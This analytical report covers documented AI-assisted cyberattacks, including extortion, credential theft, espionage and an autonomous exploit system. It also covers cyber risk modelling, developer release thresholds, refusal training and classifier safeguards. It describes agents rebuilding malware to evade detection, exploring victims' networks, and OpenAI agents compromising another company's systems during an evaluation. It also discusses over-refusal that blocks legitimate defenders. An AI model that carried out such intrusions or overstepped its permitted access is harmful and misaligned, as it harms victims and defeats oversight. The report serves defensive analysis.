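Records of banned accounts show what people asked a model to do, but often not what happened to their targets. In a few cases, investigators have traced an attack from the attacker's instructions to the theft of data from the victim's network. The most detailed reports come from Anthropic and Google. Anthropic can read what attackers told Claude and what Claude did, but it sees victims' systems mainly through those sessions. Google learns about many attacks from the victims' side, through its incident-response business Mandiant, and from servers that attackers leave exposed, so it often has to infer what part a model played.

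### An extortionist with a coding agent

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that it had banned a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for not publishing it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) calls the operation GTG-2002 and estimates that it may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for people and groups it catches misusing AI.)

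The criminal gave Claude Code standing instructions with preferred methods and priorities for choosing targets, and a false explanation of the work's purpose. Claude Code then scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses. Inside victims' networks, it extracted several sets of credentials and helped the criminal gain higher privileges and move between machines. It also wrote malware, sorted the stolen records and drafted a ransom note for each victim.

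Claude did much more than give advice, but the attack did not run by itself. Anthropic says Claude provided real-time assistance and guidance during the break-ins, which suggests that a person was using it at the time. Claude also analysed victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, so the criminal, who had already chosen extortion as the goal, did not need to know what a particular victim could afford.

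The evidence about harm is less complete. Anthropic's report gives the range of ransom demands as $75,000 to $500,000 in one place but mentions some above $500,000 in another, and it does not say how much victims paid. Anthropic published simulated exchanges instead of the original logs, so outsiders cannot see how often Claude failed or how much the criminal had to correct it.

### What 80 to 90% of the work means

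Three months later, Anthropic reported on a campaign by GTG-1002, the state-sponsored espionage group that also had the highest risk score among the accounts Anthropic had banned. The company attributed 80 to 90% of the tactical work to AI, but outside researchers doubted that the attack had been so autonomous.

If such a percentage measures the AI's share of actions, an agent's mistakes can raise it. An agent that fails nine times before succeeding adds ten actions to the AI's total, while a skilled person might have needed only two.

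The percentage is much better evidence of uplift if it refers to skilled labour. Suppose AI takes over a share *a* of the hours an operation would otherwise need, and people spend an extra share *r* of those hours checking its work. The same team can then run 1 / (1 − *a* + *r*) times as many operations. With no checking, that is five times as many at 80% and ten times as many at 90%, the two ends of Anthropic's range. If checking took 10% of the original hours, the multiples would fall to about 3.3 and 5.

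Neither way of counting measures how much a decision matters. A person may spend only five minutes choosing whom to spy on, and that choice may still shape the whole campaign.

By September 2026, Anthropic had found that every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, worked in the same way. Two cases from its report that month differ in how people divided the work with a model.

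### Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to leak it unless the victim pays. Anthropic caught several groups of suspected affiliates using Claude and tracks them together as GTG-50014. The groups used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Mythos.

One operator began by downloading 1.8 million Android apps and searching them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. A parallel search collected developers' access tokens. Together, these searches supplied the first credential for most of the operator's confirmed breaches. The app search used an existing scanning tool, so AI may have added little to this step beyond helping to build the system around that tool.

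Claude seems to have mattered more after the attackers had broken in. They often gave it a general goal, such as using a credential or retrieving certain data, and let it examine the victim's systems, write and run programs, and keep trying until it finished. The attackers may not have understood those systems themselves. In the break-in that began with one developer's token, they had full control of the victim's cloud environment after about three hours.

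Those three hours cover only the successful privilege escalation, not the search for the token or any failed attempts with other tokens. The time also depends on the victim, because a key with far too many permissions could give a human intruder control within minutes.

Anthropic attributes nearly all of the work in another theft to AI agents. An affiliate broke into an online software vendor and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 companies in about 34 hours, an average of about one set a minute. An intruder who reaches a vendor's token storage can copy many sets at once, so the total may depend as much on how the vendor stored the tokens as on how fast the agents worked.

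Attacks in which the AI acted more autonomously did not necessarily have more victims. In a separate attack on a software vendor, Claude helped the intruder understand the vendor's systems, create tokens with higher privileges and build tools for exporting data. The intruder seems to have used Claude more as an assistant, but still took data from thousands of customer organisations. Anthropic notes that a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises it investigated.

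In one documented theft, the affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They also claimed that they could control the electric-car chargers an energy company had installed in customers' homes, but this is less reliable because extortionists have a reason to exaggerate.

### A Russian-linked espionage group

The group Anthropic calls GTG-20006 was more selective in its spying. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and defence companies. Anthropic considers the group's activity consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state espionage group.

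A human chose each target and otherwise mainly refined the instructions for the automated work. Claude helped build and run the phishing operation. Under the group's direction, it also ran commands on victims' systems, harvested credentials and moved through networks. Agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, kept modifying it until the products no longer detected it.

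The group took email records from at least eight organisations. It also broke into a government technology authority in North Africa, where it used stolen credentials for a remote-access system to reach the server that managed the authority's accounts. From there it took the full credential database, more than 300,000 national identity records, and registry data on over half a million companies.

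Automatic rebuilding of malware could make defence harder. Normally, when defenders learn to recognise a malicious program, its makers have to spend time on a new one. If agents do that work, the attackers lose much less time. Anthropic suggests that, "at least in theory", capable attackers can now get past detections faster than defenders can develop them. It gives no figures for how long the rebuilding took or how often the new versions escaped notice on a victim's network, where defenders can also detect malware by its behaviour.

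Some of the group's work ran without a human, such as scheduled jobs that renewed stolen tokens and collected data from victims' cloud storage. We can't infer from this that a model was making decisions, because a scheduled job can be an ordinary program that repeats the same steps.

Anthropic notes that Microsoft published a report in July 2026 on a method the group had used to steal data and deliver malware through hotel Wi-Fi. The report makes the thefts more credible, but it is not evidence of how much the group delegated to Claude.

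### Thousands of credentials in six hours

In the second quarter of 2026, Mandiant investigated an attacker, probably a financially motivated criminal, who had compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* reports that the attacker planned, built and ran the campaign using an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for agents. The agents managed the vulnerability scanning and fixed problems as they arose, without human intervention.

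SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the attacker had broken into an organisation's cloud infrastructure before assembling this system. The six hours therefore exclude that break-in, and may also exclude the time someone spent writing the playbooks the agents followed. The stolen credentials belonged to third parties. By working from the first victim's cloud, the attacker made the traffic appear to come from a legitimate organisation.

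Preparation time matters less if the attacker can reuse the work. If the playbooks took a week to write, for example, the first campaign would take a week and six hours, but the next might take only six hours.

Google separately found an exposed server that held more than 23,800 secrets, including API keys for cloud and AI services. Software on the server organised the stolen secrets and checked whether they still worked. Google sees a shift from infostealers towards agents that search servers for credentials.

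There were fewer victims than secrets, because one company can leak hundreds of keys, and some of the 23,800 may have expired or given access to nothing important. But even if only 5% of them (a hypothetical share) opened a useful account, the operator would have had about 1,200 such accounts, far more than one person could quickly explore by hand.

### What exploit_agent did without a human

In the September report that described these finds, Google said it had "not yet observed threat actors deploying fully autonomous pipelines" in real attacks. It evidently did not consider the six-hour campaign fully autonomous. In November, Google reported that attackers had for the first time automated both finding a vulnerability and exploiting it, without human involvement.

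Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that the evidence came from another exposed server. The server held exploit_agent, a system connected to several AI models. When a popular web application gets a security update, exploit_agent compares the code before and after to work out which flaw the update fixed. It then writes and runs an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. Such an exploit works only against organisations that have not yet installed the update.

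The September and November statements are compatible because the November finding came from the most recent quarter and covered particular stages of an attack. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* reports that Google distinguished its cases from attacks that are autonomous at every stage.

| Stage | What Google found | Did it run without a human? |
|---|---|---|
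| Comparing code and identifying the flaw | exploit_agent did this | Yes |
| Writing the exploit | exploit_agent did this | Yes |
| Launching the exploit | exploit_agent did this | Yes |
| Choosing victims | An apparent interest in French media, entertainment and education websites | Unclear |
| Exploring networks, guessing passwords and keeping access | Scripts on the same server | Unclear |
| Stealing data | Victims' data on the same server | Unclear |

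The human's role is least clear in the stages closest to credential theft. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google does not establish that an exploit written by exploit_agent led to the theft of the data on the server. Google also does not disclose how many organisations the operator attacked.

Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, made a stronger claim in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, calling this the first example Google had identified of an attacker automating the whole process "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". Her wording does not make clear whether exploit_agent got into real organisations or only tried to. Even if it got in, the data could have come from the operator's password-guessing scripts instead. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, was more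 cautious in the same article and spoke of an "attempted break-in".

Some coverage overstated the evidence. TechRadar's headline, *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, implies that the whole attack was automated, when only a few stages were. Google encouraged such readings by declaring that the era of autonomous attacks had arrived. The system may have been an early trial, since a comment in its configuration called it a pilot.

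An exploit that runs without a human may also fail. In October 2026, developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work then appeared online. A system that launches whatever it writes might fail most of the time, though this may not bother its operator much if each attempt costs little.

Even on the narrowest reading, attackers' use of AI had changed quickly. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) had found that attackers, like ordinary users, mostly asked models for help with research and troubleshooting. Some already used agents to scan targets and check for vulnerabilities, but Google had not yet reported a system that turned a security update into an exploit and launched it by itself.

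### Familiar methods, less labour

Most of these attackers used methods that defenders already knew. Anthropic writes that none of the operations in its September report depended on an entirely new technique. John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers are mostly still targeting known problems that nobody has fixed, but faster and on a larger scale. Verizon's analysis of AI-assisted malware supports the same conclusion.

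In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a program that exploited a previously unknown flaw to bypass two-factor authentication. Google had high confidence that criminals had used AI to help find and exploit the flaw, but it inferred this from the code, which contained tutorial-like comments and an invented severity rating. The criminals would still have needed a valid password, and Google may have stopped them before they used the program.

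The larger change was that each victim required less human work. Anthropic reports that individual operators handled dozens of victims in parallel. One of them, a French-speaking political activist using stolen AI keys, targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14.

Cheaper attempts also change which organisations are worth attacking. A criminal interested only in money has reason to attack when the chance of success times the payoff exceeds the cost. For example, a hypothetical target might offer a 5% chance of $20,000, or $1,000 per attempt on average. Attacking it would lose money if each attempt required $2,500 of skilled labour, but would be profitable if an agent cut the cost to $250. Small organisations that once had too little to steal could therefore become targets.

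Speed also increases the number of victims, because attackers can strike before organisations install updates. In August 2026, attackers hit hundreds of organisations through two flaws in the print-management software PaperCut. They began four days after the flaws became public and probably used AI to build and test exploits and to compile a list of targets, according to TechRadar. In one intrusion, they gained administrator rights over the network within minutes of getting in. Most of the vulnerabilities that Verizon tracked were still unpatched after a week, so an attack on the fourth day would usually come before the patch was installed.

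Working fast can also make attackers easier to catch. Help Net Security reports that Google found the agent frameworks attackers use "trade stealth for velocity" and leave recognisable traces in network traffic and code. Google expects later versions to be stealthier, but for now companies that watch their networks closely may be able to spot these traces.

Human attackers have generally kept the decisions that matter most to them, which Anthropic lists as choosing targets, reviewing results and turning stolen data into money. These tasks can limit how far an operation grows, since one person can review only so many break-ins. But models and other software are taking over parts of these tasks too. GTG-2002 had Claude work out ransom amounts, and the server that held 23,800 secrets checked the secrets automatically.

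The companies that report these cases have a commercial interest in how people read them. According to The Free Press Journal's *Google Says 'Era Of Autonomous Attacks Has Arrived'*, Google presented its November findings alongside its AI defence product and argued that people working at human speed cannot defend against machine-speed attacks. Anthropic sells Claude, the model that attackers used in its cases, so dramatic cases also advertise what the model can do. However, Google also made a less dramatic statement in September, when it said it had seen no fully autonomous pipeline.

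The FBI has provided some independent evidence that attackers use agents. On 13 November, it warned that attackers had been using an open-source agent framework since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors. The framework was built for penetration testing, so its misuse is another example of the dual-use problem.

These cases don't show how much difference AI made, because nobody observed the same operations without it. A skilled team without AI might have needed three days for the cloud takeover that took GTG-50014 three hours, or it might also have needed three hours. The published cases are also a poor guide to average performance, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones and says they are not typical. If a hundred criminals gave an agent a stolen token and only one succeeded, that case would be the most likely to appear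 in a report.

Earlier attacks by the same groups could provide a rough baseline. Investigators could compare attacks from before and after ShinyHunters affiliates began using AI, measuring how long the affiliates took to get from a first credential to a victim's data and how many victims each operator handled. They would need to include failed attempts and match victims with similar defences. Even then, part of any difference could come from new affiliates or from the existing ones becoming more experienced.

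## From test results to risk estimates and release thresholds

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before anyone can count the break-ins it contributes to, and test scores alone aren't enough to make that decision. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) pointed out that nobody had linked particular scores on a cybersecurity benchmark to concrete threats. A developer could therefore know that a model solved half the hacking exercises in a test without knowing whether it would help anyone carry out a ransomware attack.

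Some researchers try to close this gap by estimating the harm in dollars. Most developers instead name a dangerous capability in advance and promise certain safeguards if a model has it.

### Four numbers that multiply

The expected yearly harm from one kind of attack is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes per year, times the success rate, times the damage from each successful break-in.

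| Invented example | Without AI | With AI | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Success rate | 2% | 3% | 1.5 |
| Harm per success | $50,000 | $50,000 | 1 |
| Expected harm per year | $500,000 | $1.44 million | 2.88 |

Together, these changes almost triple the harm, though none looks dramatic on its own. Because the factors multiply, researchers can compare their logarithms to estimate how much each contributed. By that measure, the extra attempts account for 44% of the increase, the higher success rate for 38% and the new attackers for 17%.

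*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to nine kinds of attack. The attackers range from an amateur who diverts invoice payments to a state agency that steals weapons designs. Two scenarios center on credentials. In one, a criminal buys stolen logins and uses them to take data for extortion. In the other, a criminal collects logins with an infostealer and sells them. The remaining scenarios cover denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a service with traffic), ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large electricity suppliers.

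### A ransomware attack, step by step

To estimate the chance of success, Murray and colleagues split each attack into ATT&CK tactics. They kept a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the attack, then estimated the chance of success at each step for an attacker who had managed the previous ones. These are their central estimates for a ransomware attack on a small company, without AI:

| Step | Chance of success |
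|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% |
| Running the attacker's programs | 50% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% |
| Exploring the network | 85% |
| Lateral movement | 65% |
| Collecting data | 90% |
| Keeping control of the compromised machines | 90% |
| Exfiltration | 85% |
| Encrypting the victim's files | 80% |

Multiplying the probabilities of success at each step gives a 6.4% chance of completing the attack. The victim then pays about 30% of the time, so each attempt has a 1.9% chance of producing a ransom.

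A model that made initial access certain would raise the 6.4% only to 10.7%, because the other steps would still stop most attackers. A model that raised every step's chance by a tenth (from 50% to 55%, for example) would raise the total to about 15%. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, accordingly advises companies to look for the bottlenecks in an attack where AI could meaningfully help attackers.

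The baseline is uncertain because criminals don't publish their failures. Murray and colleagues considered figures of 150, 350 and 400 attempts a year for a ten-person ransomware group, and settled on 200. At a success rate of 1.9% per attempt, 200 attempts would yield about four ransoms a year. But the figure of 400 assumed that such a group needs about 12 ransoms a year to keep going. Either the group makes more than 200 attempts, or it succeeds more often, or it can survive on fewer ransoms.

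### Why credential theft is hard to see in the model

Murray and colleagues did not give credential access its own step in this ransomware attack, although it is common in real ones. They left it out partly because an attacker can sometimes manage without it. They also wanted to avoid counting it twice, because they had already included extracting stored passwords under privilege escalation, as an alternative to exploiting a software flaw.

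When either of two independent methods is enough, the chance that at least one works is *A* + *B* − *AB*, where *A* and *B* are the methods' individual chances of success. If the flaw worked 50% of the time and the passwords 40%, for instance, the attacker would gain higher privileges 70% of the time. Treating credential access as an additional required step would wrongly count attacks as failures when they succeeded through the flaw without needing a password.

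A single estimate for privilege escalation doesn't show how much AI helps with stealing credentials. A defender deciding whether to spend money on protecting passwords or on installing updates would need separate estimates for credential theft and for exploiting unpatched software.

The scenario about selling credentials has a different gap. Most of the harm comes after the sale, when the buyer uses the login, but Murray and colleagues estimated this stage only roughly, while modelling the seller's phishing and infostealers in some depth. They also considered only buyers who used the credentials for ransomware, although a buyer could commit fraud or spy on the company. They suggest replacing the rough estimate with a detailed one by joining this model to the ones for later attacks.

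### From a benchmark to a distribution of harm

Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks to estimate how these numbers would change with AI. Cybench is a set of CTF challenges, and BountyBench uses real vulnerabilities from programmes that reward people for reporting them. They asked nine security experts what each factor would be if attackers had a model that could solve a particular task and every easier one.

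The experts gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then revised them. Each expert made about 50 estimates for the small-company ransomware attack alone. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five fictional specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

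Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' answers. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range and multiplies the values to estimate yearly harm. After many runs, the results show how widely the harm could vary, given what the experts believe. Using one expert per run matters because someone who expects AI to help a lot with one step may expect the same for others. Mixing experts within a run would let high and low guesses cancel out and make the total look more certain than it is.

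Even deciding which tasks a real model can solve takes some guesswork. The best agent on BountyBench at the time had found the flaws in five of the 47 tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. Those ranks add up to 113, so the team looked for the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks added up to no more than that. The first 14 add up to 105, so the team treated the agent as able to solve tasks 1 to 14 and nothing harder, although it had failed 12 of those 14 and solved three much harder ones.

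### What the estimates found

With the best models of late 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing. It rose further with hypothetical models able to solve the hardest tasks in both benchmarks. Depending on the scenario, the main cause was more attackers, greater damage or an improvement in attackers' chances of success, but never more attempts per attacker. AI seemed to help ransomware groups much more against small companies than against large ones.

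In the espionage and large-company ransomware scenarios, expected harm fell. Claude's explanation was that current AI tools would create friction for skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them. But part of the fall came from how it expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as the number of attackers, Murray and colleagues used a distribution with this mean:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

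Suppose the most likely number of attackers is 10 in the baseline, with a range of 5 to 100. The high end pulls the mean up to about 24. If the most likely number with AI is 11, with a range of 8 to 16, the mean is about 11. The most likely number has risen by a tenth, but the expected number has fallen by more than half, only because the second range is narrower. Claude often gave narrower ranges than the baseline in these scenarios, so the falls are poor evidence that AI makes such attacks less dangerous.

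The rises also depend on Claude's judgement. In the one scenario that both the human experts and Claude estimated, their probabilities differed by 6% on average, but Claude's estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. The humans expected a much larger increase in total harm, more than ten times larger in some comparisons. If the other eight scenarios follow the same pattern, their estimates are lower than human experts would have given. The human experts may also be wrong, since there are no known outcomes to check any of these predictions against.

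Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. I think the exercise is still useful because it makes disagreements specific. A critic who thinks 65% is wrong for lateral movement can change it and see how much the final estimate changes, which isn't possible with a rating of "moderate risk".

The estimates also assume that, after release, attackers can use the model's full capabilities and defenders don't improve in response. In the invented example, AI added $940,000 of harm a year. If safeguards prevented three quarters of that, $235,000 would remain. A developer deciding on a release needs both figures, and the second depends on how well the safeguards work against people trying to get past them.

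### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models, has two thresholds for cyber capability. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

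OpenAI considers a model Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find flaws unknown to the software's makers and develop working exploits "of all severity levels" for them, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out complete, novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. For a Critical model, OpenAI wants to guard against malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions. Its agents gave it reason to worry about both in July 2026, when they compromised another company's systems while running a cyber evaluation.

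GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High. The company did not have definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out. In August, OpenAI again said only that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. By 1 September it believed that Astra had reached it, and Astra became the first Critical model that month.

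Part of the evidence came from the rebuilt ExploitBench, for which OpenAI used 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. In this test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser into the computer running it, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

This is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. It is weaker evidence that Astra can do so in "many" critical systems, as the first condition requires, because OpenAI described only one browser and one operating system in these expert assessments. The framework also gives no number for "many" and no test for "hardened". OpenAI could therefore have defended a lower classification but chose the more cautious one.

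Because of the classification, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, although its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also gives the July incident as a reason. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the new restrictions included isolating the model more strictly and encrypting its saved versions. OpenAI can still release a model that reaches the Critical level. It later judged its safeguards for Astra good enough for release, with the most advanced cyber capabilities limited at first to a small group of testers.

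### Google, Anthropic and the European Union

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties its threshold more directly to harm. A model reaches the critical level for cyber if it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. A tester can check whether a model exploits a hardened browser, but checking Google's condition requires an estimate like the ones Murray and colleagues made. In practice, Google sets an alert threshold below the critical level and uses tests to detect when a model may be getting close.

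If a model crosses the alert threshold, Google investigates further and prepares a response. At the critical level, it recommends protecting the model's files against insiders and well-resourced criminals, because a thief who copied them could remove the safeguards. Before an external release, the company must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body must approve it. For cyber misuse, these checks on the model's safeguards do not apply to internal use.

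Google also considers what other companies have released. If another public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. This reasoning makes sense for a single release, but if every developer follows it, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. Google acknowledges part of the problem when it writes that its recommended security levels will work only if the whole field adopts them.

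In the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate and committed to testing for it, but set no formal threshold that would trigger a fixed set of safeguards. This let the company adapt its response in a field where the same capabilities can serve attack and defense. It also made it harder for outsiders to hold Anthropic accountable, because no test result committed it to a particular response.

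The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, it lists cyber offence among four risks that every signatory must assess. Signatories must consider whether a model lowers the barriers for attackers or increases the damage they can do. They must also define in advance what level of risk they will accept, put safeguards in place and report their assessment to the EU's AI Office. The code sets no common cyber threshold, so signatories can accept different levels of risk.

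### When caution decides the label

"Cannot rule out" is a reasonable standard when wrongly treating a model as safe would cost far more than wrongly treating it as dangerous. For example, extra safeguards might cost a developer $20 million in delays and lost business, while releasing a dangerous model without them might cause $400 million of harm. If the safeguards would prevent that harm, they are worth having when the chance that the model is dangerous is above 5%.

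The standard makes the labels harder to interpret, though. A model might get the same label whether the company thinks it is 5% or 80% likely to have the capability, as long as the company can't rule it out. The seven months between OpenAI's first High model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and its first Critical one are a poor measure of progress because OpenAI classified the first as a precaution and the second on fuller evidence. If GPT-5.3-Codex had not quite reached High in February, capabilities rose from High to Critical in less than seven months.

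Safeguards can also disrupt legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt even tasks with no obvious connection to security. A developer that sets its thresholds too low will cause such disruptions for little benefit, and may become less willing to act on the next warning.

### Who decides, and on whose estimate

Each of these companies sets its own threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether the result meets it. Google says its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. A newsletter review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the framework's stronger security standard but criticised its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

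Astra's delay shows that self-assessment can lead a company to act against its short-term commercial interest. It can't show how often companies decide in favor of that interest, because a company that finds its model just below a threshold has little to announce. Outside tests such as AISI's can reveal results that conflict with the company's account, but they don't determine where the threshold should be or whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

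Independent experts might disagree too. If eight of nine experts estimate that a model would multiply the harm from some attack by 1.5, and the ninth estimates 50, the average is 6.9 but the median is 1.5. A regulator that required action when expected harm tripled would act if it used the average but not if it used the median. Murray and colleagues found a similar but less extreme pattern in their experts' combined estimates of total harm, where a few very high values pulled the average above the middle half of the distribution.

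In the same study, the team checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, so some widened their ranges when they disagreed with the others and some hardly did. The team could not tell from this which experts know when they are unsure, and so might deserve more weight. An expert who disagrees with the group and gives a narrow range may be the only one who is right, and the team had no record of outcomes to check against.

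### When models outgrow the tests

Saturated benchmarks also limit risk estimates. The most capable model that experts considered in Murray and colleagues' study can solve very hard tasks in both benchmarks, so a much stronger model would get the same estimate of harm. The study's figures for current models are out of date, because its "state of the art" is Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one benchmark and an agent running OpenAI's o3 on the other, both from 2025.

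Developers can write harder tests, but the old risk estimates don't apply to them. If experts judged that a model solving a certain Cybench task would double the number of attackers, that estimate doesn't cover a task in a newer benchmark. Someone has to ask the experts again, and collecting their estimates takes weeks or months. That may be too slow to inform a release decision, since OpenAI went from its first public warning about Astra to a release in less than a month.

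Searching real software for unknown flaws is a test with no maximum score, which is one reason the expert assessments of Astra are stronger evidence than its 100% on ExploitBench. But nobody knows how many flaws a browser contains or how hard the next one is to find. If a model finds none in a week, it may lack the skill, or the software may have few left. And once developers fix the flaws one model found, the next model faces a harder test.

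## Usage rules, refusal training and real-time filters

Providers put several layers of protection between a model and its users, though estimates of harm often assume that attackers can use everything a model can do. Someone who asks for help stealing passwords breaks the provider's written rules, faces a model trained to refuse, and must get past filters that check the conversation as it happens. Anthropic says its own protections include writing policies, influencing training, enforcing the rules in real time and looking for new kinds of attack.

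### The written rules

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits users from breaking into systems, gaining higher privileges, bypassing authentication or exploiting vulnerabilities without the owner's authorisation. It also prohibits making or distributing malware and building tools that automatically compromise many systems. The policy doesn't list credential theft separately, but such theft usually involves one of these acts or phishing, which the policy lists under fraud. Anthropic added its rules on compromising computers and networks after its first report on misuse, in March 2025, because it thought AI agents created new risks of large-scale abuse.

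The rules on computer systems depend on permission. Users may do security research, test defences and build tools on systems they own or operate, on other systems with the owner's authorisation, or within a bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. A test that was allowed can therefore become prohibited when the tester's contract ends.

This exemption applies only to the section on computer systems, and the section on fraud has no equivalent. It covers a security firm hired to test a client's servers, but it doesn't cover practice phishing emails that the firm is hired to send to the client's employees. For those emails, the firm has to rely on Anthropic not counting an authorised exercise as phishing.

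OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) prohibits data exfiltration, creating or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing, and gives stealing credentials as an example of a clearly malicious request. OpenAI may also act against dual-use work if it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation, such as repeated attempts to link several exploits. Anthropic's written policy exempts a tester with a signed contract, but the same tester's requests could still look like escalation to OpenAI.

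### How filters divide up security work

A filter cannot check whether a server's owner has signed a contract for the work, so providers filter mainly by the kind of work. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes two blocked categories: activities that are almost always malicious, and dual-use work that Anthropic considers high-risk. OpenAI divides work similarly but puts more weight on scale. The table gives examples.

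| Kind of work | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Open to ordinary users | Reviewing code, patching known flaws, sorting security alerts | Day-to-day work of securing systems |
| Restricted unless the provider has verified the user | Exploiting vulnerabilities, building offensive tools | Large-scale vulnerability research by agents, developing chains of exploits |
| Forbidden even to verified users | Writing ransomware, mass data exfiltration | Deploying malware, unauthorised or destructive testing |

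The middle row lists work that the written rules allow but the filters stop. For example, an engineer who exploits a flaw in her company's server with permission complies with Anthropic's policy, but the filters block her by default. Anthropic therefore tells users that a block does not necessarily mean they have broken the rules.

This makes it hard to say what counts as a false positive. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on creating proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. It completed 2.4% of these tasks with its ordinary safeguards and 92% under the settings for verified defenders. The safeguards may have produced very few false positives if the term means blocking something OpenAI's policy allows to ordinary users, but if it means blocking anyone with a legitimate purpose, nearly every refusal of an honest defender was one. A published false-positive rate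 is hard to interpret without knowing which definition the provider used.

### Training a model to refuse

In refusal training, the developer has the model respond to many requests, grades the responses against its policy, and adjusts the model to make approved responses more likely. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those to steal credentials.

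Since GPT-5.5, OpenAI has added simulated environments to its training, where models working as agents must also learn to act safely. It based some of these environments on records of real cybersecurity sessions, which makes them more realistic than its earlier simulations. OpenAI also trains its models to resist jailbreaks that other models write.

Protection still differs between models released within weeks of each other. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, the cheaper GPT-6 Sol 79.8%, and GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in the family, 87.5%. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse more requests of all kinds, including legitimate ones.

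Cyber was also Astra's weakest category in these tests. Astra refused between 94.7% and 98.3% of the jailbreaks about violence and biology. A plausible explanation is dual use, since a model that refused every request mentioning passwords would fail the people who protect them. But the prompts in each category may differ in difficulty, and Luna did worse on biology than on cyber, so the comparison is only suggestive.

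A model trained this way normally has to judge a request from the conversation alone. For Astra, OpenAI added a stricter refusal boundary that it can switch on for accounts it considers higher risk. When the boundary is on, Astra refuses most dual-use cyber work that it would ordinarily help with, so the same request can get different answers depending on what each account did earlier.

### Filters on words and on internal activity

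Providers use classifiers to check both requests and answers. Checking every message thoroughly would be slow and expensive, so OpenAI first uses a fast classifier that identifies only the topic. If the conversation concerns cybersecurity or dangerous biology, the classifier passes it to a safety reasoner, a model trained to decide what kind of harm, if any, a response might cause. This model blocks responses that it puts in a high-risk category.

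Other filters examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. These partly reflect what the text is about and what the model is likely to write next. Developers can train a small classifier, often called a probe, to recognise activation patterns that tend to come before harmful answers. This may help when someone has disguised a request, because the probe doesn't depend only on the user's wording.

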